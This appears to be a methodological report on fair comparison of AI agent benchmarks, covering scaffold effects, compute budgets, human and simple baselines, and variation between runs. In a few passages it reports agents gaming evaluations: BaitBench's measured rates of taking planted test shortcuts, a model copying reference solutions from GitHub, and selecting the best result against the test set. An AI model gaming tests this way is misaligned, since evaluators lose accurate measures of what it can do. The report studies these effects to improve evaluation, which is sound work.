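Meta's eight-GPU results were 15 percentile points ahead of its one-GPU results after 24 hours, but only 3 points ahead when both had used 24 GPU-hours, a difference that may be due to chance. The 15-point lead is the relevant figure for a company with a deadline and spare hardware, while the 3-point lead is the relevant one for a researcher who pays for each GPU-hour.

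Equal hardware is usually best for comparing scaffolds, because otherwise gains from a better machine can be mistaken for gains from a better design. But an agent built to run experiments in parallel may do poorly on a single GPU, and testing it there doesn't show how well it would use eight.

Comparing agents on the same budget is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but the result can change when prices do. If evaluators report GPU-hours, tokens and the prices used, readers can recalculate the cost later. The cost has to include both the hardware and the model, because model costs alone would make Malena look six times as expensive as AiScientist.

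## Differences in scaffold and tools

Two agents can run the same model on the same machine, with the same time limit and budget, and still score differently because their scaffolds differ. Almost any design choice in a scaffold can change which tasks the agent solves.

### How scaffold features enter a score

Differences in how scaffolds handle errors are easy to overlook. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found such a difference among the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench. The tool-calling scaffold ends the trial if the model writes a tool call in broken JSON, the data format it expects. The ReAct scaffold, which has the model write out its reasoning before each action, lets the trial continue. A model that makes this mistake therefore fails the task in the tool-calling scaffold but may still recover in the ReAct one.

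More tools don't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the web company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent after engineers cut its tools from 15 to 2. The paper also cites a case where adding a tool helped. On SWE-bench Pro, WarpGrep, a sub-agent that searches the code for the main model, raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If both models gained that much, they must have been nearly tied before. The figures come from Vercel and from Morph, which sells WarpGrep, so neither is independent.

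Search access can differ even when the evaluator blocks the container's network, because some scaffolds run their web tools outside the container. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) therefore switched off those tools too, so that agents could reach only the model.

Scaffolds also have to shorten the conversation before it exceeds the model's context window. Terminus 2, the baseline scaffold for Terminal-Bench, summarises the conversation when fewer than 8,000 tokens of space remain. In some trials this came too late to leave room for another turn, so Buchanan and colleagues raised the threshold to 131,000 tokens for Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6. Even a shared scaffold may need different settings for different models.

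Stopping rules are hard to compare because evaluators state them in different units. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found published limits in tokens, turns and clock time, and converted them all to tokens. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, it used new transcripts to estimate how many tokens an agent would have used before reaching the limit. A limit of 50 turns also allows more work in a scaffold that lets the model run several commands per turn.

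A scaffold can handle so much of a task that the choice of model barely affects the score. In ComtradeBench, the benchmark that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues audited in most detail, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold used fixed code to retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the result. On one task, seven models submitted identical files. On the benchmark's leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8, while the two leading models scored 97.5.

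The researchers then left these steps to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Scores on the same task now ranged from zero to perfect. But the simpler scaffold also tests whether a model can write out all the records in a single submission. Llama 3.3 70B fetched most of the records when the scaffold handled the submission, but scored zero when it had to submit them itself.

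### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro with the standard scaffold of Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard and 55.4 percent with Claude Code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the 9.5-point gap to the scaffold alone. They took both figures from a vendor's summary, a leaderboard page that Morph published in March 2026, rather than from the records of the two runs.

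The two runs may also have differed in other ways. Zhang, Xu and colleagues classify the change as a change in tools, context and "execution", which includes the sandbox and the limits on steps and time. They report no turn limit, reasoning setting or network rule for either run. Network access can greatly affect scores on this benchmark. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and only 237 of those passes remained after they blocked the site.

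The gap between the two set-ups is unlikely to be due to chance. If both runs covered the 731 public tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points. However, the published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from Claude Code's design.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that the gap is about twice the 4.9 points separating the six leading models in the SEAL scaffold. This comparison understates the importance of model choice, because the top six models on a leaderboard usually have similar scores. But the paper also cites large gaps in other public results. Epoch AI found that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied between scaffolds by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

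### Splitting a score into its parts

To separate the influence of the model from that of the scaffold, evaluators need to run several models in the same set of scaffolds. The score of model m in scaffold s can then be written as

score(m, s) = overall average + model effect(m) + scaffold effect(s) + interaction(m, s) + noise

A model's effect is its average score across the scaffolds minus the overall average. A scaffold's effect is calculated the same way from its average across the models. The interaction is how much better or worse a model does in a particular scaffold than these two effects predict. The noise is the variation between repeated runs.

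Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in all four tau-bench scaffolds, with one trial on each of the same 15 retail tasks:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Few-shot (worked examples in the prompt) | 73.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Act (actions without written reasoning) | 66.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| ReAct | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |

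The six scores in the tool-calling and ReAct rows average 57.8 percent. Tool-calling averages 68.9 percent, 11.1 points above that overall average, and ReAct averages 46.7 percent, 11.1 points below it. Across the two scaffolds, Sonnet averages 5.6 points above the overall average, Haiku 1.1 below and GPT-4o 4.4 below. Adding the ReAct and GPT-4o differences to the overall average gives a predicted score of 42.2 percent for GPT-4o in ReAct. Its actual score was 40.0 percent. The 2.2-point shortfall reflects noise and the interaction between model and scaffold, which can't be separated with a single run.

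Switching scaffolds changes the average by 22.2 points, while the best and worst models are only 10 points apart. However, ReAct is an outlier, and the other three scaffolds average between 62.2 and 68.9 percent. The choice of scaffolds also affects how the models rank. Haiku's average is higher than GPT-4o's across tool-calling and ReAct, but lower across all four scaffolds.

Each of the 15 tasks is worth 6.7 points. When the researchers repeated Sonnet's tool-calling run with identical settings, its score rose from 73.3 to 86.7 percent. That change is twice Sonnet's lead over the other two models in the tool-calling row, so the table can't establish a ranking of the models.

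The evidence that ReAct is worse is somewhat stronger. All three models scored lower with ReAct than with tool-calling, although no single model's drop was statistically significant. Across the models, 15 task results were better with tool-calling and 5 were better with ReAct, but these 20 results are not independent because the models attempted the same tasks.

### Two larger experiments with different answers

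Two other studies each tested three models in three scaffolds. The table shows each model's scores in its worst and best scaffolds, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Benchmark | Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
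| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (642 tasks) | GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 0.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (642 tasks) | Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (642 tasks) | Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested models on SWE-bench Verified with three scaffolds. The first had no retries or self-checks. The second added retries, simpler tool descriptions and a compressed context. The third also checked every step and could return to an earlier state. They ran every combination of model and scaffold twice, with the same 50-step limit. The average score was 53.2 percent with the first scaffold, 58.0 with the second and 63.2 with the third, while the models' averages across scaffolds were within 2 points of each other. They calculated that the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

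That ratio depends heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. They picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. Each of the three models came first in one of the scaffolds, but the leads were 0.5 to 2.5 points on 100 tasks, so these changes in order could easily be due to chance.

Dan and colleagues found a much smaller scaffold effect on SWE-Bench Pro V2, their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. They ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The choice of model accounted for 2.7 percent of the variation in whether a trial succeeded, and the choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3 percent. Differences between tasks accounted for 32 percent, and most of the rest was variation between individual runs.

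The choice of tasks limits how much difference the scaffold can make here. Two of the three models solved at least 96 percent of the tasks in their best scaffold, which left little room for improvement. The scaffold made more difference to Inkling, the weakest of the three, which solved 32 of the 51 hardest tasks in OpenCode and only 21 in Pi.

Scaffolds can also differ in token use when their scores are similar. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, although its scores were only 1.5 points apart.

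Some of the measured scaffold effect came from mismatched software versions, not from how the agents worked. With Pi and OpenCode, the agent and the grader used different versions of Node, a program for running JavaScript. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt part of the project with its own version and the grader then crashed. Those trials counted as failures.

### Agreement between rankings

A scaffold that helps every model equally raises all the scores without changing their order. Anyone comparing models therefore needs to know how far different scaffolds agree on the ranking. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate this from HAL's results for 54 models on nine benchmarks. Their measure runs from 0 to 1:

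agreement = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + I + E/n)

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, T is the variance from different models being better at different tasks, and I is the variance from the interaction between model and scaffold. E is the remaining variation, and n is the number of tasks. The scaffold effect itself isn't in the formula because it shifts every model by the same amount.

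As the number of tasks grows, T/n and E/n shrink towards zero and agreement approaches M/(M + I). This limit, which adding tasks cannot change, is 0.8 if M is four times as large as I and 0.2 if I is four times as large as M.

The lowest estimate was 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, with a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The highest was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, with an interval from 0.631 to 0.947. The intervals are wide because HAL has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, but they don't overlap, so the ranking of models probably does depend more on the scaffold on Online-Mind2Web than on CORE-Bench Hard. The models on Online-Mind2Web may also be closer in ability, which would lower agreement even if the scaffold's effect varied only modestly between models.

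HAL also recorded many ungraded trials of tau-bench's airline tasks as failures, which would look like a scaffold effect in any analysis of those records.

HAL's data are much more reliable for ranking complete agents, meaning fixed combinations of model and scaffold, than for ranking the models inside them. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, agent rankings scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while model rankings scored between 0.148 and 0.841. On Online-Mind2Web, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

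Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84 percent probability that changing the scaffold has more effect than changing the model on which tasks an agent solves. Two scaffolds could therefore have the same pass rate while solving quite different tasks.

### Codex CLI and Terminus 2

One scaffold may outperform another partly because it is faster. Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in both Codex CLI and Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the same reasoning setting. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with Terminus 2 than with Codex CLI, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower.

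The researchers then extended the time limits to 32 times the original. The gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Most of the original gap therefore came from timeouts in Terminus 2 rather than from tasks the models could solve only in Codex CLI. Under the original limits, GPT-5.4 mini in Terminus 2 had timed out more often than it had given wrong answers.

Codex CLI's speed still helps someone who needs an answer within the standard time limit, but the 20-point gap is misleading as a measure of which tasks GPT-5.4 can eventually solve.

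Averages over many models can hide gaps like these. Buchanan and colleagues note that the original Terminal-Bench study found that scaffold choice mattered less, on average, than model choice.

### A matched check on BaitBench

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that improves the public test score but fails on hidden data. It measured how often agents took the shortcut, rather than their pass rate, and found no significant scaffold effect.

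In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 ran in Codex CLI and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. To check whether the scaffolds explained the difference between the models, the researchers reran both in OpenCode and matched the new runs with the old ones. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9 to 58.0 percent over 112 comparisons, and Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1 to 67.0 percent over 97. With equal weight for each combination of task, dataset size and prompt, the changes were +4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and −4.2 for Sonnet 4.6, and both confidence intervals included zero.

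This is good evidence against a very large scaffold effect on shortcut-taking, but not against a moderate one. If the runs were independent, each change would have a standard error of more than 6 points. The two changes also went in opposite directions, so the gap between the models fell from about 20 points to 9. That could be chance, or the scaffold may affect the two models differently. We can infer little about pass rates from this result, because a scaffold could make an agent much better at finishing tasks without affecting its honesty.

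### One common scaffold or each model's own product

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use when comparing models. The decomposition shows what each choice leaves in the result. Write M for a model effect, S for a scaffold effect and I for an interaction. If models A and B both run in scaffold s, the expected gap between their scores is

M(A) − M(B) + I(A, s) − I(B, s)

If A runs in its own product a, and B in its own product b, the gap is

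M(A) − M(B) + S(a) − S(b) + I(A, a) − I(B, b)

Testing two models in the same scaffold removes the scaffold's overall effect from the comparison, but the scaffold may still suit one model better than the other. In the tau-bench results, Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-4o by 6.7 points when both use tool-calling, by 13.3 when both use few-shot or ReAct, and not at all when both use Act. The sample is too small to tell how much of this variation comes from the interaction between model and scaffold.

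*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for a common scaffold. Its benchmark runs every model with the same code, prompts and retry rules on 300 tasks, including office work, video analysis and professional consultations. The paper rejects product scaffolds because a product's score reflects its engineering as well as the model. Products also change between releases, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce the score later.

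Ye and colleagues checked whether their scaffold favours Anthropic's models. They found that no company's models lead on every measure. They also found that the scaffold rejected 1.1 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's tool calls as malformed, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 1.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

These observations make a strong bias towards Claude less likely, but they don't show that the scaffold suits all models equally. The rejection rate across all 14 models was 3.3 percent, and the six lowest rates were all 2.1 percent or less, so some of the other models must have had considerably higher rates. A model could also make well-formed calls and still work better with different tools. Running some of the models in a second scaffold would be a more direct test.

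One reason to test models in product scaffolds is that people use them there. Developers can also adapt a product to their own model, and those adaptations may not work as well with other models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case in which a Terminal-Bench scaffold tuned for one model produced a lower score with another. A common scaffold could therefore understate what a model can do in its developer's product.

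Dan and colleagues follow this approach for most of the Claude and GPT models in their main results, which ran in Claude Code and Codex CLI. The other models ran in mini-SWE-agent. They attribute each score to the combination of model, scaffold and reasoning setting, so readers should not credit it to the model alone. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.2 percent in Claude Code, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2 percent in mini-SWE-agent. The 6-point gap could come from the models or the scaffolds, since Inkling's score varied by 7.5 points between scaffolds on the same tasks.

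Evaluators can report scores from both a common scaffold and the developer's own instead of choosing one. Buchanan and colleagues ran models in Terminus 2 and, where one existed, in the developer's scaffold. Readers can use the Terminus 2 scores to compare models and the other scores to compare products. The difference between a model's two scores shows how much it gains from its developer's product, and their time-limit experiment shows that part of that gain may come from speed.

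Each additional scaffold requires another full set of runs. To separate the effects of model and scaffold, Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose testing a minimum of two models in each of two scaffolds, with everything else held fixed. That is enough to reveal a large interaction between those particular models and scaffolds, but two scaffolds are a small sample of the ones people use. Hardy and colleagues recommend testing models in several scaffolds when the aim is to rank the models themselves. For someone choosing between two finished products, the product scores are the relevant ones, because the scaffold is part of what they are buying.

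## Comparing agents with human experts and simple baselines

A score of 60 percent could be a breakthrough or something a short script could match, so researchers compare the agent with a baseline, such as a do-nothing program, a simple search method or a group of human experts. A gap is evidence of progress only if the comparison is fair. Developers who spend months tuning their agent and an afternoon on the baseline will probably see a gap even if the agent's design adds nothing.

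Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, traced one such gap to a default configuration that random search lacked. They studied a system in which a language model proposes hyperparameters, the settings a programmer chooses before training a model. After one evaluation on each of eight datasets, the system's average validation accuracy was 88.7 percent, compared with 83.7 percent for random search. But the system always tested a fixed default configuration before calling the language model, so the language model had no part in that first result.

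When random search started from the same default, the system led it by only 0.2 points after two evaluations and trailed it by 0.37 points after twelve. On held-out data, the language model's proposals were no better than the default.

### Simple methods against elaborate agents

The best-known test of simple baselines for agents dates from 2024. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, re-evaluated three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents ran their code on example tests supplied with each problem. If it failed, they debugged it, explored alternatives or wrote reflections on what had gone wrong. The researchers compared them with three much simpler strategies that used the same example tests:

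- Retry: call the model up to five times, until the code passes.
- Warming: do the same, but raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random, with each attempt.
- Escalation: start with a cheap model and move to more expensive ones after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, with no significant difference between them. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50 percent more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. The earlier papers had credited debugging and reflection with gains that plain retrying could also produce. Kapoor and colleagues note that these techniques may still help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

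In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran a similar test on systems that search for better programs by having a language model repeatedly modify earlier ones. One baseline asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best. The other worked in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully. The table shows how often each baseline did at least as well as the more complex system.

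| Tasks and competitor | Shared limit | Independent programs | Programs in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems, against ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| MLE-bench competitions, against AIDE | 24 hours, one GPU | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation problems, against ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs per problem | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Independent sampling did poorly on MLE-bench, so learning from earlier attempts probably helps there. The evidence on the mathematical problems is limited because ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each one. Still, the more complex systems had no consistent advantage over sampling in rounds.

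The same study shows how a prompt can favour one side. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Three runs per prompt are too few to measure the effect, but a baseline without the hints could easily look like a worse search method.

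Older optimisation methods can also perform about as well as agents. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods 24 hours of GPU time each to improve the training of a small language model. An agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 to edit the training code reached an average error of 0.9770 bits per byte. TPE, a standard method that learns which settings have worked, reached 0.9768.

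The paper ranks TPE ahead of the agent, but the difference is about a tenth of the variation between runs, so the two are effectively tied. The comparison also wasn't fully equal, because the 24 hours exclude the language model's response time, which favours the agent, while people had chosen the range of values TPE could search. The best result, 0.9739, came from combining Opus 4.6 with another classical method.

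Measuring an agent's ability to choose between its own ideas also requires a baseline. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents proposed five inexpensive experiments and ranked them. Their top-ranked experiment was more likely than a random pick to be the one auditors valued most. However, the study found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had proposed first.

### Equal budgets and the choice of a winner

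Suppose agent A has a 50 percent chance of solving each task in one attempt. Agent B has a 30 percent chance but costs a quarter as much per attempt, so the same money buys four attempts. If the attempts are independent and a perfect checker picks a correct solution whenever there is one, B fails only when all four attempts fail, so it solves 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, of tasks. If the two agents cost the same per attempt, A should also get four attempts, and it would solve 94 percent.

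B's advantage depends on both assumptions. If B always solves the same 30 percent of tasks and never the others, extra attempts add nothing. An imperfect checker also lowers the result. If the checker accepts all correct work and 20 percent of wrong work, and B submits the first solution the checker accepts, B solves about 61 percent of tasks.

The checker that chooses among an agent's four patches must not be the benchmark's hidden grader, because someone using the agent would have no answer key. They would have to rely on the tests that came with the task, new tests or a vote among the answers. If an evaluator runs all four patches through the hidden grader and counts any pass as a success, the result is pass@4, which isn't comparable with the score of an agent that could submit only one patch.

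Repeated tries at the hidden grader also increase false passes. At the 8.5 percent false-pass rate that Datacurve estimated for SWE-bench Pro, at least one of four independent wrong patches would pass 30 percent of the time.

Independent attempts are also a useful baseline for agents that work for a long time. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, asked whether agents gain more from continuing than from starting again. They rated solutions with Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. If one group contains n independent attempts and another contains m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best overall. The first group therefore wins with probability n/(n + m), which corresponds to an Elo lead of

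400 · log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts thus adds 400 points, whatever the task's scoring scale, provided there are no ties. Liu and colleagues ran four agents on 14 open-ended problems with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents initially gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, but all four were gaining less by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points higher than using them all in one session and 355 points higher than splitting them among ten. A single long run may therefore understate what an agent can do with its token budget.

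### Selection on the test set

Noise alone can make an agent appear better than a baseline if developers choose the agent's best result but run the baseline only once. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent, all with a true pass rate of 50 percent, on 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 59 percent on average, while a baseline of the same quality will average 50. An agent that sees its test score after every submission can likewise select its highest-scoring one.

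Gideoni and colleagues observed this effect when they compared methods for designing scaffolds to solve competition mathematics problems. Each method tried dozens of scaffolds and kept the one with the highest validation score. On the test set, the chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 points. The accuracy of a fixed scaffold that took a majority vote among several answers fell by only about 5 points, so harder test questions probably explain only part of the drop. The majority vote beat all the scaffolds chosen this way. When the researchers re-evaluated the most promising candidates with more repetitions before choosing, they found a scaffold about as good as the majority vote.

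Developers can avoid rewarding noise by selecting an agent on validation data and then running it on a test set not used in the selection. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) goes further by testing the selected agents on four benchmarks other than the one used to select them.

### What a human baseline has to match

Comparisons with people add sources of error that don't arise between programs:

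| Condition | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Instructions | One side has to guess a scoring rule that the other can read |
| Tools and internet | Experts work more slowly without their usual software and references |
| Time | A short limit favours whoever starts faster |
| Compute | Extra GPUs let one side test more ideas |
| Feedback | One side can improve its work using scores that the other never sees |
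| Incentives | People on a fixed fee may stop at an adequate answer |
| Expertise | Specialists in another field are a weaker baseline than "experts" suggests |
| Attrition | People who struggle drop out, while the agent's failures count |

A competition can lose most of its entrants before they are scored. The data-science competition in the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) received more than 400 registrations, but only 80 people, in 29 teams, made successful submissions. If the others left because they found the tasks too hard, the remaining scores overstate how well a typical entrant would do.

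Leaving failed attempts out of an agent's average can also make the agent look better than it is. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build AI agents for a simulated business user, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. The paper compares their attempts with the average of three successful builds by an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, which excludes any failed builds. The agent still did worse than the better human attempt on most tasks. The participants could use Opus 4.8 themselves, so the result shows what a person can add to the model rather than how people perform without it.

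Giving agents and human experts the same time and budget doesn't guarantee that they will put in equal effort. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents in two case studies spent less than half of their budgets for model calls, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. A person might have used that time to improve the work.

Readers can judge such differences only if evaluators report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how evaluators recruited them and what resources they had. It also asks evaluators to justify summarizing human and model scores differently, such as by comparing a best score with an average.

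### How the time limit changes the winner

On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR published in 2024, agents scored far above human experts when each had two hours, but slightly below them when each had eight. A study that used only the two-hour limit would have found a large advantage for agents. The experts probably needed much of the first two hours to understand the problem, while the agents could start testing solutions almost immediately.

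Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern over longer periods. They used the same grader to score two newer agents and re-score old submissions to a programming contest. The agents made most of their progress within a day, while the ten best contestants kept improving and overtook them within days. Because these were the top contestants, the result is weak evidence of how a typical programmer would compare.

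### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on how well they choose experiments and interpret the results. Its eight tasks cover problems such as selecting training data for a language model. The model or expert describes each experiment, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, always writes and runs the code. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU or 120 hours in total. Models and experts see validation scores but not the test scores that decide the result.

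The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about their topic for 4 to 16 hours before they started, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task.

The main measure compares how much GPU time the model and the human expert need to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

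This result is more impressive because the model's score is an average over six runs per task, while the human score is the best of several expert attempts. Even if the model and the experts were equally good, the human score would usually be higher.

The result also holds at different time limits. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut all the runs short, Opus 5.5's figure stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every limit from 10 to 40 hours, so there was no reversal like the one in RE-Bench within that range.

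The exact figure of 2.3 is much less certain, for several reasons:

- It comes from an indirect comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn measured Opus 5.5 against the older Opus 5.0, then converted the result using models that they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts.
- The confidence interval covers variation between tasks and between model runs but treats the expert results as fixed. With an average of three experts per task, different recruits could have changed the baseline noticeably.
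- Opus 5.5 had the highest score of 20 models, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The next two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 1.7 and 1.6, with intervals that include 1.

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, but its final solutions were only slightly better than the best expert's. They averaged 1.14 on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. It mostly reached expert-level results sooner.

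The fixed coding agent removes differences in programming skill, but it may still suit some researchers better than others. The experts had more than five experiment descriptions rejected per run, mostly for missing details, while Opus 5.5 had about one rejected every two runs. Rejections used no GPU time, so they didn't directly lower the experts' efficiency. A Claude coding agent might also follow another Claude model's descriptions especially well, but the study didn't test this.

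TasteVal's tasks have fast, clear scoring, unlike much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation scores in a separate test on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the original expert baseline fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts might also have done worse under those conditions.

The evidence supports the claim that Opus 5.5 used GPU time more efficiently than the best of a few experts on well-defined problems, but it doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures a different kind of research judgement by asking models to choose between pairs of research proposals and comparing their choices with experienced researchers' choices. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels only about 77 percent of the time, so even an expert would score well below 100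 percent.

### When the conditions can't match

Some differences between people and agents are unavoidable. An evaluator can restart an agent with no memory of its last attempt, but a person who repeats a task remembers it. Human studies therefore need new participants for each attempt, or different tasks in a varied order. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) recommends random assignment or a balanced order for this reason, and warns that repeated agent runs can't show how much people's productivity varies.

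Other differences are worth keeping. Taking away experts' normal software would make the conditions more alike, but it would create a weak baseline that nobody uses in practice. *Between Spark and Silicon* similarly advises against switching off useful features of an existing workflow to make a new agent look better. Whether the experts should have AI assistance depends on the question. If the question is whether an agent could replace a company's current way of working, the baseline should be staff with the AI tools they already use. A study of what people can do unaided should exclude those tools, as TasteVal did.

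Evaluators can also use cost to compare people and agents that work at very different speeds. METR (2026) proposes the "expenditure horizon", the total budget for labour, model use and computing above which people become more cost-effective than an agent. In an illustration based on a contest to train a small language model faster, METR estimates that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder points out that the study covers only agents working alone, although researchers usually work with AI.

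The average TasteVal run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. On four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against cost, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the experts at every budget they observed. Matching the experts' cost would have meant spending about 30 times as much on the model, which might have widened its lead.

A single efficiency ratio doesn't show how the two sides would compare at other budgets. In a separate note, METR (2026) explains that the ratio at one score fully describes a model's ability only if better models reduce the cost of reaching every score by the same proportion. METR sees some reason to think newer models instead improve most when spending is high.

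An unmatched comparison can still support a claim about whole setups, for example that an agent produced better results than a particular group of experts for less money. But because labour prices, tools and time limits also affect the result, it can't show that the agent is more skilled.

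## Designing, testing and reporting a matched comparison

Two agents with the same hardware, tools, time and budget can still get different scores by chance, because an agent rarely takes exactly the same steps twice. Before looking for the cause of a gap, evaluators need to know how much each agent's score varies from run to run.

### How much a score changes between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 trials in total. The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, although nothing had changed between runs. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4 percent in a small scaffold, with single runs between 28.8 and 32.4 percent.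 A developer who ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a 3-point gain.

Half of the combinations ran at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Their scores still varied about as much as at normal settings. Runs at temperature 0 can differ because rounding differences in the software and hardware that run the model can change which token is most likely. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in the small scaffold by 11 points, so an evaluator who chose it to reduce noise would have tested a weaker agent.

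A tiny difference early in a trial can decide the outcome. In one Django task, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median, a developer needs about 9 runs of each agent for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement at the 5 percent significance level. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs of each. If an agent solves nearly every task, or almost none, its score varies less between runs, so fewer runs are needed.

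### Variation between tasks and between reruns

Repeating the same 500 tasks doesn't show how an agent would do on 500 others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, therefore splits the variance of a score into two parts. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, the variance between tasks is the variance of pᵢ, and the variance between reruns is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With N tasks and K trials per task, the standard error of the pass rate is

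√((variance between tasks + variance between reruns / K) / N)

Extra trials raise K, which reduces only the rerun part. Extra tasks raise N, which reduces both.

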